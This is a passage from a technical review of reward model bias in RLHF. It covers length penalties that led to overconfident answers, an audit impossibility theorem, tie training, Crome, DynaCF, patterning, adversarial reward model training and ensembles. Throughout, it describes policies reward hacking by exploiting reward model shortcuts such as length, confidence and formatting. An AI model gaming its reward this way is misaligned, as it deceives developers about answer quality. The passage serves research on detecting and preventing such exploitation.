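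Without the penalty, stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause these changes. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as a harmful substitution, with overconfidence replacing length.

An experiment by Fein and colleagues suggests why confidence might rise. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and compared the scores with those of the direct versions. All five of their reward models, including the one used in the GRPO runs, scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged instead, the models' accuracy in ranking it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. So under a length penalty, a policy that drops its hedges gets a higher score from the reward model and a smaller penalty for length.

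A simpler explanation is that the penalty removed useful tokens. A small model may answer a factual question better if it first writes down related facts, and a shorter answer leaves less room for them. The model would then be overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell, rather than because it had started using confidence to earn reward. The sizes of the changes fit this explanation, since accuracy fell by 15 points while confidence rose by only 4. The stable MMLU score fits both explanations, because choosing a letter takes few tokens.

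The label "harmful substitution" would be correct either way, because it requires only that another shortcut changed and true reward fell, not that the first caused the second. But the remedy depends on the cause. If the policy is exploiting the reward model's bias toward confidence, the developer should correct that bias as well. If the answers are missing useful content, the developer should weaken the length penalty.

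Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Keep the length penalty but remove the reward model's preference for confidence, for instance with Fein and colleagues' linear probe for hedging. If accuracy recovers, the preference was to blame.
- Tell the policy trained without a penalty to answer as briefly as the penalized one. If its accuracy also falls to about 0.41, the missing tokens are enough to explain the loss.
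- Train with the length penalty alone, without the reward model. If confidence still rises, it does so because hedges cost tokens, whatever the reward model prefers.

Runs with equal KL divergence would also help, since a strong penalty may simply push the policy further from where it started.

The researchers also chose the penalty by hand instead of estimating the reward model's length bias. Their definition requires a correction to reduce the reward's reliance on length, but a penalty larger than the original bias could leave a stronger reliance in the opposite direction. At $\lambda = 8$, an answer that is 34 tokens longer loses 2.7 points. The experiment therefore shows that a length penalty can have serious side effects, but it is weaker evidence about corrections that match the size of the bias.

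Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, did not change significantly in these runs. In a separate study, the same team looked at 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, and other users had judged that they had. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt, so a penalty on length might be expected to increase endorsement. But the GRPO runs measured sycophancy differently, by how often the model flips its answer, and a correlation between length and endorsement in ordinary responses doesn't guarantee that penalizing length during training will change endorsement.

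Lamparth and colleagues also point to results from other groups that look like substitution. In one, some reward hacking remained after a length penalty, and in another, training a model to be consistent led to misaligned behavior elsewhere. Those groups instead attributed their results to incomplete coverage and distribution shift, so the findings are related to the GRPO result but don't replicate it.

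### Why no audit score can tell the outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that adding tests for confidence and sycophancy to a benchmark can't, in general, detect substitution. Their theorem covers any score that depends only on the original reward, the corrected reward, the true reward and the listed features, all measured on the audit distribution. Ranking accuracy and style-controlled accuracy are examples. Including the true reward makes the result stronger, because real benchmarks don't have access to it.

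The proof constructs four cases in which every such score is identical but the outcomes differ. In each case, the reward is $r = q + \ell + c$, the true reward is $q$, and the correction removes the length term $\ell$. The three features are independent and normally distributed on the audit distribution. The cases differ only in how length correlates with the other two features under the reference policy. By the mean-shift formula, removing a weight of 1 on length changes the average of another feature by $-1/\beta$ times its covariance with length.

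| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | $+0.5/\beta$ | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | $-0.5/\beta$ | $+0.5/\beta$ | Success with drift |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | $-0.5/\beta$ | $-0.1/\beta$ | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | $-0.5/\beta$ | Overcorrection |

(Any positive number below 0.5 works in place of 0.1. To keep the rewards bounded, the proof also cuts off the reference policies' normal distributions far from the center.) The audit answers don't come from any of these reference policies, so they contain no information about the correlations that determine the outcome.

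In the third row, confidence falls from $1.5/\beta$ to $1/\beta$, so the policy relies less on the second shortcut after the correction. This counts as substitution only because the definition accepts a change in either direction. Setting the length–confidence correlation to −0.5 fixes this. Confidence then rises from $0.5/\beta$ to $1/\beta$, the changes in quality are the same as before, and the theorem still holds. Quality also falls by about 5% at equal KL divergence, so this version doesn't depend on the scale of the reward either.

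The theorem shows that identical audit scores can accompany different outcomes, but not how often they do. It also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the reference policy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that if they do, and $\beta$ is known, a developer can estimate the outcome by weighting each audit answer in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$. This imitates sampling from the optimized policy, but it soon becomes impractical as $\beta$ falls. In the three-feature example at $\beta = 0.5$, 10,000 weighted answers carry about as much information as 64 answers from the optimized policy. At $\beta = 0.25$, they carry less than one.

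A second theorem shows that a test can distinguish the outcomes if it also includes answers from the policies optimized before and after the correction. This is nearly true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by the average changes between those two policies, which are what the test measures. The theorem is still useful because it specifies what a developer needs to measure.

The measurement requires several things that are hard to get:

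- **A list of shortcuts.** The developer has to know which features to track and which of them are spurious. A passing result means that no substitution occurred among the features on the list, and the policy may have moved onto something else.
- **The true reward.** The developer needs trustworthy judgments of the new answers. A judge with the same biases as the reward model would approve of the answers that exploit them.
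- **Features that can vary separately.** Two features that always change together can't count as separate shortcuts.
- **The optimal policy.** The outcome classes describe exact optima at a given $\beta$, and a real training run only approximates one.

Averages can also hide changes. If a policy becomes overconfident on half of the prompts and underconfident on the other half, its average confidence may not change. The developer also has to allow for noise from a finite sample. Lamparth and colleagues suggest counting a change only if it exceeds its margin of error, and they deliberately don't correct for testing many features at once. With 20 independent features at the 5% level, this would flag at least one by chance 64% of the time, so testing many features will often make a plain success look like a success with drift.

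The scheme also has a gap when a feature is partly genuine. Length usually counts as relevant to the true reward under the scheme's definition, so if a correction for sycophancy makes answers longer, the change doesn't count as drift unless the developer has declared length spurious.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with best-of-$n$ or a short training run, against at least two reference policies from different model families. They also want developers to report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. The recommendation to use more than one reference policy follows from the proof, in which the reference policy alone determined the outcome.

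### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None of them reported enough to establish a plain success.

True reward fell in at least one setting in five of the works. For two of these, the evidence comes from the team's own best-of-$n$ tests of published length corrections. None of the five declines can be confidently classified as overcorrection or harmful substitution, because telling them apart requires knowing whether the policy's use of another shortcut also changed. For example, balancing the training data for length produced a worse policy in Bu and colleagues' experiments, but it isn't known whether that policy also became more confident or more sycophantic.

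Another twelve works tested a trained policy or selected answers and found an improvement, but did not report changes across a stated list of other shortcuts. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that success, success with drift and harmful substitution are all still possible for these twelve. Harmful substitution is possible only if the reported improvement wasn't a gain in true reward, perhaps because a biased judge measured it. If it was, the only open question is whether it had side effects.

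The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on true reward under a policy, so their results are consistent with any outcome. No work in the survey measured the policy's confidence, which is the feature that changed in the GRPO runs.

These numbers show what researchers reported and don't estimate how common substitution is. Most of the works came out before anyone had proposed this standard, and a method that nobody tested for drift may not have caused any. The survey does show that the published record isn't enough to make such an estimate.

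### Classifiers swap shortcuts too

Substitution also occurs in classifiers. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li and colleagues (2023) showed that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, gives a similar warning and adds that the usual tests check only whether a model avoids known shortcuts, not whether it has learned the features that matter for the task.

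In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) works out when this happens in a simple linear classifier. Each shortcut has a strength, and so does the real signal. The classifier labels an image correctly if the real signal and the shortcuts that point to the correct label together outweigh the shortcuts that point to the wrong one.

Suppose a classifier has to recognize a type of car, and the real signal has strength 2. There are also two shortcuts, the background with strength 1.5 and a nearby object with strength 2.5. When the background points to the correct label but the object points to the wrong one, the total is $2 + 1.5 - 2.5 = 1$, so the classifier gets the image right. Removing the background shortcut changes the total to $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, and the classifier gets the image wrong. The classifier now looks more dependent on the object, although the object's strength hasn't changed. The background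 had been offsetting the object's effect, just as the reward for length had been holding down confidence in the three-feature example.

The skeptic is right that the basic mechanism isn't specific to reward models. But in Alavi's model, removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst group of images. In the example, the worst group is the one where both shortcuts mislead. Its total rises from −2 to −0.5, which is still wrong but closer to right. Once the real signal outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, the classifier gets every group right, so a developer doesn't have to find every shortcut.

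Alavi's simulations of the linear model support this analysis. Accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 comparisons, and 98.4% of the predicted declines occurred. When the shortcut was removed from only half of the training examples, just 35% of the predicted declines occurred, so the swap depends on how thoroughly a developer removes the first shortcut. The theory also assumes that the shortcuts are independent once the label is known.

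The worst-case guarantee no longer holds once a policy is optimized. In the repaired version of the proof's third case, removing the length bias lowers true quality even at the same KL divergence, because that bias was offsetting a harmful preference for confidence, which the policy now follows.

Optimization also changes how often the remaining shortcut matters. Removing the background shortcut doesn't change a classifier's inputs, so if 2% of the images contain misleading objects, 2% still do afterward. A policy, however, can produce more of the answers that the remaining bias favors. In the three-feature example, 2.3% of the reference policy's answers are more than two standard deviations above its average confidence. At $\beta = 0.1$, optimizing the original reward increases this share to 11.5%, and optimizing the reward without the length term increases it to 50%.

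## Remedies that bring the policy's search into training

A developer who corrects a finished reward model has to know the bias in advance, and the policy can still exploit whatever the correction missed. The alternative is to change the training so that the reward model trains on its own mistakes before a policy exploits them. Classifier researchers have done this by adding edited examples, reweighting the data, collecting examples that fool the current model, and combining several models. All four methods have counterparts for reward models, but only some of the experiments optimized anything against the resulting reward model.

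### Ties that differ only in a shortcut

NLI researchers edited sentences to break the link between a shortcut and the label, with mixed results. Moya and colleagues' tie training does something similar for preference pairs. It adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a shortcut, and picks the winner of each pair by coin flip.

Write $m$ for the difference between the two scores in a tie. Averaged over both possible labels, the Bradley–Terry loss is

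$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest at $m = 0$. Since the two answers have the same quality, only the weights on shortcuts can move $m$ away from zero, so the tie penalizes those weights and no others.

In the earlier linear approximation, $\theta = 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Because a coin flip decides the ties, they add nothing to $\mu$, the average differences between winners and losers, and add only to the shortcut's own entry in $\Sigma$. If a share $s$ of the pairs are ties, and their length differences have a mean square of $v$, the solution is the same as if the length entry had grown by $t = sv/(1-s)$. The table applies this to the earlier two-feature example, with $s = 0.3$ and $v = 5$, and again omits the common factor of 2.

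| Average length difference | Quality, no ties | Length, no ties | Quality, with ties | Length, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.54 | −0.09 |

Ties shrink the length weight towards zero, whether it is positive or negative, and never push it past zero. This is an advantage over balancing the average length and subtracting a frozen length expert, which both turned a harmless weight into a penalty on length.

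Ties also suit features that are partly genuine signs of quality, such as length. For the question about replacing an inner tube, a developer can pair a complete answer with the same answer plus some padding. This teaches the reward model to ignore padding without teaching it anything about answers that are longer because they contain more steps. Someone still has to judge that the two answers are equally good, but that is easier than deciding how much length should count in general.

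Ties have a drawback when the reward model has only a noisy measure of quality. In the earlier example of this kind, enough ties would stop the model from using length as a stand-in for quality, but the correlation between reward and true quality under the reference policy would fall from 0.76 to 0.71. At equal KL divergence, the quality gain would be about 6% smaller. That loss may be acceptable if the link between length and quality is likely to break.

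Moya and colleagues tested ties on the hotel task described earlier. They made 30% of the pairs ties between hotels of nearly equal value, giving one hotel all the impressive but irrelevant attributes, such as a large lobby. These ties raised accuracy from 64.2% to 86.7% when they reversed the correlation between the attributes and value, and from 74.0% to 82.9% when they removed it. Accuracy stayed at 92% when the correlation was intact. Ties in which the attributes still tracked value helped less, raising accuracy under reversal to 76.9%. In a separate sweep, making half the data ties raised accuracy under reversal by 22.3 points, and 11.4 of those points came from the first 10%.

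These tests use fixed pairs. Moya and colleagues also used a linear reward to pick the best of five fixed items, and ties reduced its losses there too, but no model wrote new answers to raise its score in any of these tests.

### Which ties help most

The derivative of the tie loss with respect to $m$ is $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. It is zero if the model scores the two answers equally, 0.23 at $m = 1$ and 0.48 at $m = 4$, so training on a tie changes the model only if it currently scores the two answers differently. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this to choose a few ties from a large pool. They train a model without ties, compute $m$ for each candidate, and keep those with the largest $|m|$.

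If the policy is log-linear and the shortcut differences in the pool follow a suitable normal distribution, the expected reduction in shortcut reliance from one tie is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$. The expected reduction is therefore about twelve times as large for a tie with $m = 2$ as for one with $m = 0.5$.

The language model experiments used 5,000 ordinary pairs and a pool of 2,000 ties. In a new version of the hotel task, each tie showed the same hotel twice, for example once as a Standard property with a large lobby and once as a Budget property with a small one. In the other task, the researchers inserted blue diamond emojis into answers, usually putting more in the safe answer, and made ties by deleting the emojis. The table shows accuracy with the correlation reversed.

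| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Without any ties, accuracy on the hotel task was 30.5%. On the emoji task, using all the ties lowered accuracy on the original distribution from 96.1% to 92.6%, as expected when a model stops using a cue that works there.

A further result shows why accuracy is the wrong thing to watch. When the already biased hotel model was trained further with all 2,000 ties, its accuracy under reversal rose to 80.2%. But the average squared score difference between answers that should have tied also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8, whereas training from scratch with ties brought it down to 0.48. The typical score difference was therefore about 5.7 after further training and 0.7 after training from scratch. If a policy were optimized against these scores at $\beta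 = 1$, a difference of 5.7 would multiply the odds of the better-decorated answer by about 300, while a difference of 0.7 would only double them. Some of the rise from 27.4 to 32.8 might reflect a general growth in the scale of the scores, which would amplify quality differences too. Still, accuracy on a test set would have improved greatly even though the model had become no less sensitive to the shortcut.

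### Shortcuts outside the tie

A tie only affects shortcuts that differ between its two answers. In the earlier three-feature example, if the training pairs come from the reference policy, enough ties between answers that differ only in length would give the same weights as training without access to length. The policy's drift in confidence would stay at 0.16 standard deviations, whereas subtracting the length term raised it to 0.40. These ties avoid the substitution that subtraction caused, but they don't reduce the existing drift in confidence.

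Real edits rarely change one feature at a time. Suppose that shortening an answer by one unit also removes hedges, which raises confidence by 0.4 units. The score difference between the two tied answers is $w_\ell - 0.4\,w_c$, where $w_\ell$ and $w_c$ are the weights on length and confidence. If $w_\ell = 0.08$ and $w_c = 0.2$, the difference is zero, so training on this tie corrects neither bias. A policy can then raise its confidence without shortening its answers to gain reward. To detect the biases, the developer needs other ties in which length and confidence vary separately.

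### Pairs built without naming the shortcut

RRM (robust reward model), a 2025 method, creates tied pairs without knowing the shortcut. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, RRM takes two answers written for other prompts, attaches them to the current prompt and labels them a tie. Neither answer helps with the current prompt, so whatever makes the model prefer one of them is probably a shortcut. Another method, by Kim, Oh and Lee, creates tie-like pairs specifically for length. Both methods add many pairs, so training takes more compute.

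In the earlier split of the score into $a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$, an irrelevant prompt mostly tests $b(y)$, the part that depends on the answer alone, which would include a general preference for long or well-formatted answers. The theory behind tie training doesn't cover these ties, because the two answers usually differ in content as well as style. A clear answer and a garbled one would also count as tied, though clarity has some value under almost any prompt.

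There is also a loophole. A reward model could first check whether an answer addresses the prompt, and use length only if it does:

$$r(x,y) = g(x,y)\,\big(q(x,y) + 0.3\,\ell(y)\big)$$

with $g = 1$ for relevant answers and $g = 0$ for irrelevant ones. This model scores every irrelevant tie perfectly and keeps its whole length bias on the answers that a policy will actually write.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines irrelevant-prompt ties with pairs that train the reward model to recognize quality. Its method, Crome, uses a language model to list the attributes that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite an answer so that one of them gets better or worse. The original and the rewrite form a preference pair with a known winner. An improved answer may also be longer, so Crome also places the same two answers under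 an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. It then keeps only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and Bradley–Terry training, accuracy on RewardBench was 79.1% for an ordinary reward model, 83.5% for RRM and 85.5% for Crome. Srivastava and colleagues also ran best-of-$n$ on 2,985 prompts and had GPT-4 compare the answers that Crome and the ordinary model picked. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

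| $n$ | Crome's pick better | Ordinary pick better | Tie | Crome's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome's lead grows with $n$ only because ties become rarer. It wins two-thirds of the decided cases at every $n$, so its advantage stays about the same under this much optimization. The KL divergence is only about 2.5 even at $n = 32$, and GPT-4 may favor longer answers. Against RRM, Crome won 45.5% to 22.0% at $n = 32$, almost the same as against the ordinary model. This suggests, indirectly, that RRM's higher benchmark score did little to help it select better answers.

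Srivastava and colleagues also ran a safety test, in which the answers that Crome picked complied with fewer harmful requests and refused harmless ones at a similar rate. A reward model that had merely learned to reward refusals would have picked more refusals of harmless requests too.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) change the model instead of the data. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the reward model's hidden state into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second output head learns to predict preferences from the other part, while the rest of the network learns to make that prediction fail. The original hidden state must still be reconstructible from the two parts together.

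It isn't obvious why this should remove a length bias. The training pushes everything that predicts the labels, including length, out of the unused part and into the part that determines the reward. A penalty on the amount of information in that part counteracts this, but it doesn't distinguish length from quality. Still, Yang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on math and dialogue, a test that most of this literature leaves out. They report better policies than with competing reward models, and rewards that are less sensitive to length and sycophancy.

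### Reweighting the pairs during training

A developer can also keep the original pairs and change how much each one counts. DynaCF (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to edit the surface of each preferred answer, for example by removing formatting or stock phrases. If the edit changes the reward model's margin a lot, or makes the rejected answer score higher, DynaCF gives the pair less weight in the loss. It repeats this check throughout training.

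Recomputing the weights during training matters. On the "Hard" split of RM-Bench, where the correct answer is plainer or shorter than the wrong one, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 41.3% with ordinary training and 50.0% with DynaCF. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights once, before training, the score was 38.5%, worse than with no reweighting. Which pairs teach a shortcut depends on what the model has already learned, so a diagnosis goes out of date while the reward model is still training, before any policy is trained against it.

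Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, choose the training pairs' weights by their estimated effect on a benchmark. They sample many slightly different versions of a trained reward model and check, for each training pair, whether versions that fit the pair better also do better on each split of RM-Bench. From these covariances, they calculate weights that should raise accuracy on Hard while lowering it on Easy, and train a new model with them. The "Normal" split in the table pairs answers of the same style.

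| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Gap between Easy and Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (DynaCF's baseline) | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% | 50.0 |
| DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% | 41.1 |
| Ordinary (patterning's baseline) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 45.2 |
| Patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 17.0 |

Patterning removes more than half of the gap, mostly by taking away a preference for style, but makes the model no better at comparing answers of the same style. DynaCF improves these comparisons but leaves a gap of 41 points, so a policy trained against it could probably still earn reward through formatting.

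Wang and her co-authors use RM-Bench both to set the weights and to measure the result, so an outside check is important. On one such check, RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points. A version that targeted each RM-Bench subject area separately raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered it on RewardBench 2 by 4.3. The method does make side effects easier to trace. When accuracy collapsed on safety prompts that a model should answer, the researchers traced this largely to a small class of training pairs and confirmed it with an ablation.

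The next table compares the methods that don't draw new answers from the policy.

| Method | Shortcut named in advance? | Main test | Other effects examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Yes, in the language model tests | Fixed pairs with shifted correlations | Accuracy on the original distribution |
| Selective ties | Yes | Fixed pairs with shifted correlations | Accuracy on the original distribution |
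| Crome | No, but a language model names the qualities | Benchmarks and best-of-$n$ up to 32 | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Benchmarks and PPO | The reward's sensitivity to length and sycophancy |
| DynaCF | Yes, through its editing rules | Benchmarks | Accuracy by subject area |
| Patterning | Through the benchmark's splits | Benchmarks | Accuracy by subject area |

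Only two of these methods had main tests that included any optimization. Those tests didn't check for side effects on the policy's stated confidence, which changed in the GRPO runs with a length penalty.

### Searching for the model's errors

HANS is a fixed test, but the examples in Adversarial NLI, which Nie and colleagues released in 2020, depended on the model under attack. People wrote hypotheses meant to fool a current model, and the successful ones went into the dataset. Nie and colleagues ran three rounds of this, each against a stronger model. This is the best argument against treating a searched-for distribution as unique to reward models.

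The argument holds for data collection. A classifier's test data can be performative, in the sense used earlier, and reward modeling can borrow the idea of repeated rounds of attack and retraining. But the dataset stops changing when the annotators stop, and the sentences a classifier receives in use aren't selected to expose its errors. A policy keeps searching throughout training. It also searches only for answers that the reward model overrates, and nobody checks an answer before it influences the next update.

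*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin et al., 2025) brings a search like the policy's into reward model training. It uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking policy that looks for poor answers the reward model scores highly. These answers become rejected examples in the next round of reward model training.

To see what such rounds can achieve, add two bad answers to the earlier example, so that the reward model overrates three answers by 5, 4 and 3 points, and the reference policy writes each with a probability of one in a million. A test on 10,000 of the reference policy's answers would have only a 3% chance of including any of the three. But at $\beta = 0.25$, the optimized policy nearly always writes the one overrated by 5 points, so a few samples are enough to find it. Suppose each round then corrects the worst remaining error without creating new ones.

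| Errors corrected | Bad answers at $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| The first | 90% |
| The first two | 14% |
| All three | 0% |

Correcting the first error hardly helps, because the policy moves to the second. This is bias substitution again, but each substitution now supplies the example needed for the next correction. The number of rounds depends on how many errors are large enough to dominate the policy's output. By the earlier rule of thumb, a one-in-a-million answer must be overrated by more than $\beta\log(10^6)$ to do so, which is about 3.5 points at $\beta = 0.25$.

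The protection also depends on the strength of the search. If the developer stops after two corrections and later lowers $\beta$ to 0.1, the threshold drops to 1.4 points and the third bad answer makes up almost all of the policy's output. The attack should therefore be at least as strong as the optimization the reward model will face.

### Fresh labels on the policy's answers

The policy being trained can serve as the attacker if people label its answers. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies roughly every week with new human comparisons. Updating the policy changes the distribution of answers that people label, so Moya and colleagues' warning that more data of the same kind doesn't help no longer applies in the same way.

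The earlier example, in which length lowered the true reward by $0.1\,\ell^2$, shows the benefit. At $\beta = 0.02$, the policy's answers ended up 5 standard deviations too long. At that length, each further standard deviation lowers the true reward by about 1 point. People comparing answers around that length would clearly favor the shorter ones, a preference the original comparisons could hardly have revealed.

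The developer should still keep the old labels. A linear reward model trained only on the new comparisons would learn a length weight of −1. If the next policy started again from the reference policy, it would in theory move 50 standard deviations in the other direction. Together, the old and new labels show that length does little harm near the reference policy and a lot of harm far from it. A reward model that can represent a curve would learn the right one from both sets of labels, and the drift would disappear.

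Fresh labels don't remove a bias that the annotators share. If annotators give length a weight of 0.1 for its own sake, they will do so in every round. With $\beta = 0.25$ and the same reference policy each time, the resulting drift stays at 0.4 standard deviations. But if each round uses the latest policy as its new reference, the drift accumulates. After $T$ rounds with the same learned reward, the policy is

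$$\pi_T(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{T\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is what a single round would give with $\beta$ divided by $T$. After five rounds, answers are 2 standard deviations longer. Each round looks mild by its own KL divergence, so the developer should also measure the distance from the original policy.

### Why ensembles keep shared errors

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that an answer which exploits one of them won't fool the rest. Suppose five models have length weights that vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, when the correct weight is zero. Averaging the five reduces the standard deviation to 0.045 but leaves the expected weight at 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, this makes the policy's drift in length more predictable, but the drift is still about one standard deviation on average.

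A more cautious ensemble subtracts a penalty for disagreement among its models. If the penalty equals the standard deviation of the five scores, it grows by about 0.1 for each unit of extra length in this example, which cancels the shared preference for longer answers. But if the models' weights on length vary by only 0.02, the penalty removes only a fifth of the bias. The penalty therefore corrects less of a shared bias when the models agree more closely.

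Eisenstein and colleagues found this pattern in *Helping or Herding?*, an early study of reward model ensembles. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and they did best when their members were pretrained separately rather than only fine-tuned separately. Some reward hacking remained even in the best ensembles, because all the members made similar errors. Separate pretraining runs can lead models to make different errors, but members trained on the same preference labels will still learn any bias in those labels.
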